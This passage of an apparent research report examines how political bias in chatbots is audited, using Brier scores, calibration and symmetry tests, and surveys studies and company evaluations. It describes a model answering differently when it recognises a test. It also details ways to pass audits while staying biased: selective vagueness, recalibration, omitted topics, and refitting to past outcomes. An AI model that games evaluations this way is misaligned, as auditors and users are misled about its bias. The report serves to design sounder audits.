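| Gives 90% or 10%, correctly | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gives 50% to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The model that rated ten claims about the minimum wage | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The last row shows why the minimum-wage model did slightly worse than one that always answered 50%. Its probabilities carried some information, but it lost more through miscalibration than it gained through resolution.

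An audit that looks only at calibration can rate the less informed of two forecasters higher. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners (20%) wins and none of the others do, so this forecaster is miscalibrated at both levels but has the better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that good calibration is harder to achieve with more informative predictions. A developer who expects only a calibration audit therefore has a reason to make a chatbot vaguer.

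Partisan raters would probably not produce the pattern in the opening example by themselves. Supporters of party A might like answers that cast doubt on a damaging claim, but they would hardly object to a firm denial of a false one. Training on their choices might move the likely claims from 90% to 50% and leave the unlikely ones at 10%. The average would be 30% although half the claims are true, and the signed gap would show the error. Vagueness that stays calibrated is more likely when the reward depends on the subject of the answer. A party's rating guide might favour "the facts are disputed" whenever a question involves a scandal, and a church's guide might do the same for questions about its finances. The chatbot would then be equally vague about true and false accusations.

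There is some evidence that models hedge more on one side of an issue. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models answered requests on behalf of supporters and opponents of 14 political topics. Every model hedged more when writing for opponents, by an average of 0.43 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The difference ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 depending on the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* measured hedging in prose rather than in stated probabilities, and the opponents of a policy don't all belong to one party. Still, one-sided hedging seems common enough for an auditor to test for it.

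Low resolution on one side may mean that the claims on that side are harder to judge, so it doesn't prove bias. If each accusation against party A were equally likely to be true or false given the evidence, 50% would be the right answer. The untuned checkpoint helps to distinguish bias from harder claims. If it gave about 90% to the true accusations and 10% to the false ones, the information was available before tuning, and the tuned model's probabilities no longer reflect it.

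Other kinds of fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities worse. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compared models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points on a scale where 100 is the worst possible, and a gentler method raised it by 9.1. The copy tuned on non-political preferences is therefore a useful comparison here too. In the invented figures below, ordinary tuning worsens the model's score by 0.02 on both sides, and tuning to party A's view worsens it by a further 0.14 on the claims that hurt party A.

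| Version of the model | Brier score on claims that help A | Brier score on claims that hurt A | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned checkpoint | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Tuned on non-political preferences | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Tuned to party A's view | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the vague model and the informed one judge the same claims, their Brier scores differ by an average of 0.16 per claim, with a standard deviation of 0.24. By the convention used earlier, this test needs about 18 independent claims to detect this difference, compared with 100 per side to detect a 20-point signed gap. If the model were vague about only a quarter of the claims, the test would need about 95.

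The auditor should compare each side's score with that side's earlier score, not with the other side's. Paleka and colleagues point out that Brier scores depend heavily on how common the events are. If half of the claims that hurt party A come true but only 5% of those that hurt party B do, a model that predicts 50% for every claim about A and 5% for every claim about B scores 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second.

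Reporting miscalibration and resolution separately also helps, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasting models with different scoring rules and split each model's improvement over the base model into reduced bias, added information and reduced noise. Models with similar total improvements had different mixtures of the three. The model trained with the Brier score gained the most information.

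### Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The developer usually sets aside some claims with known answers, compares the model's probabilities with how often the claims are true, and fits a formula that corrects the difference. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives two well-known examples. Temperature scaling moves every probability towards or away from 50% by a single factor, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls.

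Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe the simplest correction. If it rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%, we replace each 70% with 40%. Doing the same for every other forecast reduces miscalibration to zero. Resolution is unchanged because each day stays in its group and only the group's label changes. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, since anyone can improve calibration by relabelling, without the knowledge needed to sort the days well.

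The result of correcting a partisan model depends on whether the developer fits one correction for all claims or a separate one for each side. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to each of 200 claims, 100 that help party A and 100 that help party B. Sixty of the claims that help A are true, and 80 of those that help B are. Since 140 of the 200 are true, a single correction for all claims changes every 80% to 70%.

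| Correction | Probability for A's claims (60% true) | Probability for B's claims (80% true) | Overall calibration error | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Pooled | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 points |
| Separate for each side | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the chatbot perfectly calibrated overall but leaves a 20-point gap between its errors on the two sides. Before the correction, the chatbot overstated A's claims by 20 points and was right about B's. Now it overstates A's by 10 and understates B's by 10. The gap remains because both sides' claims started at the same probability. If the chatbot had given A's claims 90% and B's 70%, the pooled correction could have adjusted them by different amounts and removed the gap. An auditor who tests each side separately will catch any remaining error.

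A separate correction for each party also passes that test. The developer needs software that recognises which party a claim would help and applies that party's formula. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method for adjusting a predictor's outputs extends the idea to many overlapping groups. None of this requires changing the reward model, which still scores the false answer that poverty fell above the true one. The chatbot trained against it can still claim in 73% of its answers that poverty fell, and the next chatbot trained against it will learn to do the same.

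Correcting the probabilities is not necessarily cheating, because people who ask for probabilities and see the corrected ones are better off than before. But most people ask ordinary questions and read the prose answers. A developer who cites the corrected numbers as evidence that the tuning was harmless is claiming something the audit didn't test.

An auditor with access to the system can ask for the uncorrected probabilities. An outsider can compare the stated probabilities with what the chatbot asserts when asked a plain question. A mismatch on one claim means little, because a model that gives a claim a 60% probability might reasonably answer yes every time. A difference between parties would be more revealing, for example if the chatbot
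asserted 90% of the claims it puts at 60% that help party A, but 50% of those that help party B. Testing new topics is also useful, since a formula fitted to claims about wages may not work for claims about crime.

Measurements on real models confirm that this kind of correction can lower calibration error without adding knowledge. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested models that read medical images and found that rescaling cut their calibration errors by 54–77% but barely changed their ability to tell cases apart.

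In an extreme case, the corrected probabilities are nearly all the same. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tested a small Llama model on 2,000 questions, of which it answered about 58% correctly. Its stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A standard correction moved all its confidence ratings to between 56% and 61%. The calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.021, which looks excellent, but right answers then had higher confidence than wrong ones only 48% of the time.

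The model did have better information. When the researchers showed it an answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "True", a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one 67% of the time. An auditor without an untuned checkpoint could use this method to look for selective vagueness. If a chatbot states 50% for every accusation against party A, but its probability for "True" is higher for sound accusations than for unsound ones, its stated probabilities are leaving out information the model has.

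Hedna and colleagues use that hidden signal to retrain models to state their confidence more accurately. Calibration and Brier scores improved in all four models they tested. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5, however, the share of comparisons in which the right answer had higher confidence fell from 60% to 52%. Even a correction that changes a model's weights can therefore improve calibration while reducing resolution.

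### Choosing the questions

A partisan model can also pass because the auditor's questions don't expose its miscalibration. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that a model's apparent political lean depends on the questions asked. Its calibration probably does too.

In the simplest case, the audit leaves out the topics on which the model has a viewpoint. If the auditor announces in advance that the questions will cover wages and crime, a developer can tune a chatbot on immigration instead. The omission could also be accidental, because ready-made question sets often cover topics unevenly. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench. About half concerned security and defence, nearly all of them from one database of armed conflicts, and only 5% concerned politics and government. Prediction markets are also skewed, one towards sport and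 cryptocurrency and another towards personal matters such as going to the gym.

An auditor can guard against omitted topics by drawing test topics at random from a broad list after the developer has handed over the model. The auditor can also compare the tuned model's probabilities with those of the checkpoint it was tuned from on hundreds of topics, without waiting for outcomes, and then collect verdicts for the topics on which the probabilities moved most towards one party.

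Easy claims can make a serious bias look small. Suppose a model has a signed gap of 20 points on 100 contested claims per side. If the auditor adds 400 claims per side that any model would get right, such as who won an old election, the overall gap falls to 4 points. That gap is still statistically detectable, because near-certain claims add almost no noise, but it would pass a 5-point limit. Reporting the gap separately for the claims that the untuned checkpoint was unsure about would solve this problem.

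A claim can also be easy for reasons that the auditor overlooked. Researchers often test forecasters on past events, and Paleka and colleagues show how the questions can give away their answers. One dataset included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A forecaster who knows that the question has already been resolved can infer that the answer is yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers like this.

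A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. When asked in the ordinary way, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt said its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. The date might have been a guess, since reports of a possible meeting had appeared in October. Either way, a model's release date is a safer limit on what it could have learned than its stated cutoff.

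A developer can also exploit the luck of a single election by having the model answer every question that depends on the result as if party A were sure to win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning the contest rather than the chance that each answer was right. A developer could prepare one copy of a model that expects A to win and another that expects B to win, then publish the results of whichever passed. An auditor can prevent this by registering a single version before the election.

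Finally, the signed gap depends on labels for which party each claim helps. Suppose a model overstates A's claims by 10 points and understates B's by 10, but a quarter of the labels on each side are wrong. The model then appears to overstate the claims labelled as A's by only 5 points and understate those labelled as B's by 5, so the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many claims.

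Leaving out the claims that the parties label differently avoids this error, but it lets either party remove a claim from the test by disputing its label. Party A's labellers could call every awkward claim about their party neutral. If they haven't seen the model's answers, they can't target its mistakes, but they may guess which subjects to protect. It would be safer to keep the disputed claims in a separate group and calculate the gap twice, once with each party's labels. If the model favours party A in both calculations, the dispute over labels doesn't much affect the conclusion.

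### Passing without any knowledge

The vague chatbot had to know that about half the accusations were true, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even that much. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed how someone who knows nothing about the weather can give a probability of rain each day and almost certainly be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

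The 2011 survey *Calibration* explains the result as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest permitted forecast, and end up nearly calibrated. According to the minimax theorem of game theory, going first is no disadvantage in such a game if both players may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that is nearly calibrated whatever Nature does.

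The random choices are essential. If an adversary controlled the weather and could predict each forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points. Calibrating this way is also slow. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error of such strategies shrinks in general only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

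This forecaster could also pass a separate test for each side. Foster and Vohra's survey describes an extension in which the tester also checks many subsets of the days, such as the even-numbered ones, and an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on all of them. If an auditor alternated between claims that help party A and claims that help party B, the even-numbered claims would all help party B, and the forecaster could pass on both sides.

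Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to a very wide class of tests. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. A forecaster with no knowledge then has a strategy for passing it with at least the same 95% chance, whatever the outcomes are. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows what kinds of test the auditor might use, because a random choice among tests that meet these conditions also meets them.

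A pass mark based on a proper scoring rule has the same weakness. Foster and Vohra explain that the tester would have to know the best achievable score, which depends on how predictable the events are. For example, a Brier score of 0.25 is excellent for coin flips but poor for sunrises. Scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but a tester can't use them to certify a single forecaster.

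These theorems apply to forecasters who see how earlier events turned out before making the next forecast, and who may choose at random between forecasts. A fixed model that answers one batch of questions gets no such feedback. Sampling can vary its answers but can't adjust them to the outcomes. If the model gives 50% to every question and most of the answers are no, it can't revise its later forecasts. So the theorems do not imply that an uninformed model would pass the audit described in this report.

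The theorems matter more for an audit that runs month after month. A developer who refits the correction formula after every round uses past outcomes much as the theorems' forecaster does. Foster and Hart describe a very simple rule that replaces each new forecast of 70%, for example, with the share of earlier 70% forecasts that came true. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by as much as the original forecasts lost through miscalibration, without any new knowledge of the weather. The auditor can prevent this by freezing the model and its correction formula and collecting every answer before the first outcome arrives.

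### Comparing rival forecasters

Testing works better when the tester can compare the forecaster with a second, well-informed one. The test in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened and chooses the expert with the larger product. An ignorant expert has no strategy that guarantees a win against one who knows the true probabilities. Unless the ignorant expert's forecasts are close to the truth nearly all the time, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart has an upper limit that is the same for every strategy.

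*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Consider the months when one expert gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. The true frequency can't be both, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, while an ignorant one fails except in a set of cases that is small in a precise mathematical sense. This holds even if the experts randomise and see past outcomes and each other's past forecasts.

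An auditor can also catch selective vagueness through cross-calibration, using the untuned checkpoint as the rival. The tuned model gave 50% to all 100 accusations against party A. Of the 50 to which the checkpoint gave 90%, about 45 are true, so the tuned model's probability for those claims is about 40 points too low. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test would also favour the checkpoint quickly. After ten such claims, nine of them true, the product of the probabilities the checkpoint gave to the actual outcomes is about 40 times the tuned model's.

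The comparison works only if at least one of the rival experts is informed. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that when a test seldom rejects the truth and every expert is uninformed, they can all devise forecasts that are likely to pass, even without coordinating. Two uninformed experts can almost never both pass a stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test, but that version sometimes fails an expert who knows the truth.

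A checkpoint that was already vague about party A's scandals would also be a poor rival. The auditor could add models from other developers and a copy tuned to party B's view. That copy may be biased, but it is less likely to be vague about accusations against party A. The long-run guarantees don't apply to a single batch of a few hundred claims, so the auditor still has to check that any difference is larger than chance would produce.

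### Evidence beyond the test

A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' political answers shifted with clues about who was asking. Each of the other failures requires specific evidence.

| Failure | What the audit shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
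| Vagueness about claims that hurt one side | Good calibration on both sides and no signed gap | Resolution on each side, compared with the untuned checkpoint and an ordinarily tuned copy |
| One correction for all claims | Good calibration overall | Calibration on each side |
| Separate corrections for each side | Good calibration on both sides and no signed gap | Uncorrected probabilities, and what the chatbot asserts in ordinary answers |
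| Tuning on topics the audit omits | Good results on the topics tested | Changes from the checkpoint on topics drawn at random |
| Easy or memorised claims | A small signed gap | Results on claims the checkpoint was unsure about, using events after the model's release |
| A gamble on one election | Good calibration if the favoured party wins | A version registered in advance, tested over several elections |
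| Disputed labels | A signed gap that is too small, or too few claims | The gap under each party's labels |
| Adjustment to past outcomes | Good calibration in the long run | Answers from a frozen model, collected before any outcome, and a comparison with informed rivals |

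## Slanted answers made of accurate statements

A chatbot can give an auditor accurate probabilities and still write partisan answers for everyone else. In the fictional state, official figures settled ten claims about the year after the minimum wage went up. Suppose a user asks what happened that year. One possible answer is:

> Restaurant workers earned more per hour, and fast-food restaurants kept more of their staff. The state also gained jobs. Although restaurant prices rose faster than other prices, closures did not outnumber openings, and average hours in retail did not fall.

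Another is:

> Teenage employment fell, and restaurant prices rose faster than other prices. Although hourly pay in restaurants went up, neither poverty nor spending on food assistance fell.

Every statement in both answers is true. A chatbot that gives all its users the first answer, or all of them the second, could still assign the right probability to each of the ten claims. It would then have excellent resolution and no signed gap. Comparing its probabilities with what it asserts in ordinary conversation wouldn't reveal the slant either, because it asserts nothing false.

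The slant comes from what each answer omits and how it arranges the rest. Six of the ten figures help supporters of the rise and four help opponents. The first answer reports five of the six that help supporters and one of the four that help opponents. The second reports one of the six and all four of the others. Both mention restaurant pay and prices, but each puts the figure that hurts its side after "although".

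Unequal effort is harder to see, because it appears only when someone compares the answers to two similar requests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and, in a separate request, Islam. It wrote ten headed criticisms of Christianity, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique of certain laws, governments and movements. The researchers call such differences covert political bias.

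### Seven categories of covert bias

The team sorted 38 techniques into seven categories. The examples in this table apply them to the minimum wage.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Reporting the fall in teenage employment but not the rise in total jobs |
| Framing and emphasis | Opening with pay and burying prices in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing that supporters "note" and opponents "claim" |
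| Agency and causality | Crediting the law for higher pay but blaming the economy for lost teenage jobs |
| Sourcing and authority | Quoting "a respected economist" for one side and "an industry lobbyist" for the other |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a point about prices by attacking the motives of the person who raised it |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding a controlled study of teenage employment but accepting the pay figures at once |

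An audit of factual claims could catch a few of these techniques, such as misstating an opponent's argument or inventing a consensus, because they involve false statements. A double standard of proof would produce a signed gap if it also affected the chatbot's stated probabilities. But a fact-checker would find nothing false in the order of sentences, the choice of labels or the omission of a figure.

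### Training a model to treat both sides alike

To measure covert bias, the researchers paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They put both topics in each pair into the same prompts, for example "Argue that socialism is good" and "Argue that capitalism is good". Combining the 50 topic pairs with five prompt forms and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers in two ways.

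For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers together and rates their tone and framing as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The researchers use both measures because a model can easily do well on either one alone. It can sound equally cautious about both sides by hedging everything, or be helpful to everyone by arguing whatever the user wants.

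The headline figure for Helpfulness Consistency averages the ratings of all the answers and, despite its name, does not compare the two sides. A model that scores 100% on left-coded topics and 80% on right-coded ones therefore gets the same 90% as a model that scores 90% on both. An auditor should report the two sides separately, for the same reason as with calibration.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reduce the bias in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two sets of prompts. The prompts in the first set were questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the reward depended only on helpfulness. Each prompt in the second set was "Tell me about" followed by a topic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a subtly left-wing and a subtly right-wing answer to each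 prompt in this second set, and the reward was highest for an answer midway between them.

For the second set, training multiplied the reward for balance by a helpfulness factor of 3 for a useful answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced and useful answer therefore earned 4 × 3 = 12, a balanced but evasive one earned 4 × 1 = 4, and a useful but strongly slanted one earned 1 × 3 = 3.

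The table compares the results with those of four commercial models. The last column gives scores on a separate Anthropic test of whether a model helps both sides equally.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
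| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

A small model overtook much larger ones after training on about 1,000 prompts. It also came first when models from three other companies replaced GPT-5.5 as the judge, although its Sentiment Consistency fell to 45% with the strictest of them. The scores for Claude and GPT-5.5 show that a model can help both sides about equally but write about them in noticeably different tones.

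Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, it became more balanced mainly by helping everyone less. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64% to 52%.

Although the training was aimed at tone, it also changed Qwen's overt political preferences. When Qwen had to choose between two policy proposals, its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Kamala Harris scores −9.6 and Mitt Romney +9.5.

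The main weakness is that Gemini's answers define the middle. If its right-wing answers were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the trained model would learn to treat a right-leaning position as balanced. The researchers checked for this kind of failure and rejected GPT-5.5 as the writer because 55% of its pairs of left-wing and right-wing answers were nearly indistinguishable. But another language model did the checking, and the team has not tried answers written by people. The topics are also mainly American or Western, and the prompts are single questions rather than conversations.

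### What audits of chatbots have measured

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested the models behind several popular chatbots with questions from the Polarization Research Lab's earlier study of perceived slant. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%.

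Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the *Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Evidently, a company's stated viewpoint doesn't reliably predict what its chatbot writes.

The *Post* had told the models to write at most 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way. A critic repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and got similar results with the *Post*'s instructions, but the share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. When the critic then dropped questions on which few Republicans support the supposedly right-wing answer, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, the share fell to 16%.

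The word limit therefore makes the 80% figure a bad estimate of how often people see one-sided answers. The limit could still be a useful stress test, since it leaves room for only one argument, and OpenAI's model nearly always gave the left's. Counting each side's arguments can also miss a slant. When the critic had AI judges look for any preference between the sides, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned at least slightly left, although most gave right-leaning arguments real consideration.

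The *Post* sent its questions to the models directly, with no information about who was asking. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project instead tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. It recruited 160 users in five states in the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension asked ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory.

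The team repeated the question under the same setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes. On average, an answer with memory differed from one without by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. The answers with memory also moved towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The team found no substantial differences in tone or cited sources, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised.

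The results are preliminary and the average effect is tiny, though individual cases can be striking. For one Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, turning memory on moved the rating from 0 to −3. As in Barnes's scenario of assistants that please their users, such slants can cancel out in an average, and an auditor who uses a fresh account won't see them.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any stored memory. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models about contentious topics using the terms each side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing only the terms reversed the side a model's answers supported in 17% of cases for open models and 4% for closed ones. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative also moved their answers towards the user's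 position.

The largest of these audits, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), concerned the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a collection based on real users' requests. Each prompt presented the proposal neutrally, as a good idea, or as a bad idea, which made 148,302 prompts across six models. Another language model judged how far each resulting text supported or opposed the proposal, though the planned check by two human coders was not yet complete.

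Given neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 proposals, regardless of their political direction. Grok also differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero. A calibration audit could not have found this difference, because a policy proposal is neither true nor false.

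*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that the Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the study placed every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every proposal and come out closest to the party with the mildest positions. A model can also score near zero when its texts take opposite sides. Grok scored −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, with 12 texts in favour, 25 balanced and 37 against.

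### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a question in charged liberal language to one in charged conservative language. A version of GPT-5 then scores ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
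- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI notes that slant can occur "even when individual facts are correct".

On a bias scale from 0 (none) to 1, the older o3 model scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotional ones, and charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, but that figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations because it includes answers on every subject.

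Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

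Readers may distrust a company that grades its own model, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs of answers. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. However, two language models that agree could still miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

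Anthropic now regularly includes the test in its releases, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on political even-handedness. By October 2026 the company was reporting a score of 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site ran its own test on two of those models and found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm or contradict the 99%.

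A score this high also leaves the test little room to show further improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures of bias might give quite different results. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 90% for equal help but 39% for equal tone.

### When equal treatment is inaccurate

Symmetry tests, unlike calibration tests, can give the wrong result when the evidence for two opposing requests is not equally good. Suppose one user in the fictional state asks a chatbot to explain how the minimum-wage rise reduced poverty, and another asks how it reduced teenage employment. Poverty did not fall, so an accurate chatbot has to correct the first user. Teenage employment did fall, so the chatbot can help the second user, with a caution about what caused the fall. A judge who wants equal depth and evidence in both answers would conclude that the chatbot is biased against supporters of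 the rise.

A developer could correct the score by having the chatbot invent a fall in poverty or withhold the teenage employment figures, but either change would make its answers less accurate. The problem can equally affect the other party. If opponents ask how the rise reduced employment in the state and supporters ask how it raised restaurant pay, the accurate answers favour the supporters.

The researchers who developed consistency training recognise this danger, and their list of techniques includes false balance, which means presenting a fringe view as the equal of a consensus. They say that their method leaves consensus positions alone and targets only the contested space between left-wing and right-wing framings. But the reward is highest at the midpoint between two slanted answers, and they accept that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus. If one side's answer about a policy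 contains mostly true claims and the other's mostly false ones, the midpoint is a poor target.

Calibration and symmetry tests therefore make different mistakes:

| What the chatbot does | Calibration test | Symmetry test |
|---|---|---|
| Selects true facts that help one side | Passes it | Catches it |
| Puts more effort into one side's requests | Passes it | Catches it |
| States probabilities that are too high for one side's claims, in balanced prose | Catches it | Passes it |
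| Corrects a false claim that one side makes | Passes it, correctly | May fail it, wrongly |
| States accurate probabilities but gives true and false claims equal space | Passes it | Passes it, wrongly |

Using both tests would catch the first three faults. It would also help explain the fourth result, since an auditor who finds unequal treatment can check whether the evidence was unequal too. A better approach is to build the symmetry test from the answer key. The auditor would pair requests only if their factual premises are both true or about equally likely, and then expect equal treatment. Requests about values, such as an essay on whether the state owes workers a living wage, need no adjustment for evidence.

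The two tests together would still miss the last fault in the table. An auditor could find it by calculating what share of the settled facts on each side an answer reports. The first answer about the minimum wage includes 83% of the facts that help supporters and 25% of those that help opponents, while the second includes 17% and 100%. Comparing shares is fairer than requiring equal numbers, because the evidence may favour one side. An answer with three facts from each side would include half of the supporters' facts but three-quarters of the opponents'. This measure gives every fact equal weight and leaves out tone, so it can't show what impression an answer leaves.

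### Testing what readers come to believe

Carl Shulman proposed a more direct measure in the 2024 interview about AI and public reasoning. After people read a text, testers ask them questions with known answers to check whether their beliefs are accurate. A text can fail this test even if every sentence in it is true.

A reader who knows nothing about what happened in the fictional state might read one of the two answers and give 95% to claims it reports as true and 5% to claims it reports as false. For every other claim, the reader might guess 70% or 30%, whichever fits the answer's slant. The signed gap for the reader's beliefs would be 32 points towards the supporters after the first answer and 67 points towards the opponents after the second, while the chatbot's own signed gap would still be zero.

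The reader's Brier score is about 0.16 after the first answer and 0.25 after the second, and a score of 0.25 is no better than answering 50% to everything. So the first answer informs the reader but also misleads them, while the second makes them much more partisan without informing them. The test should therefore report both accuracy and the signed gap.

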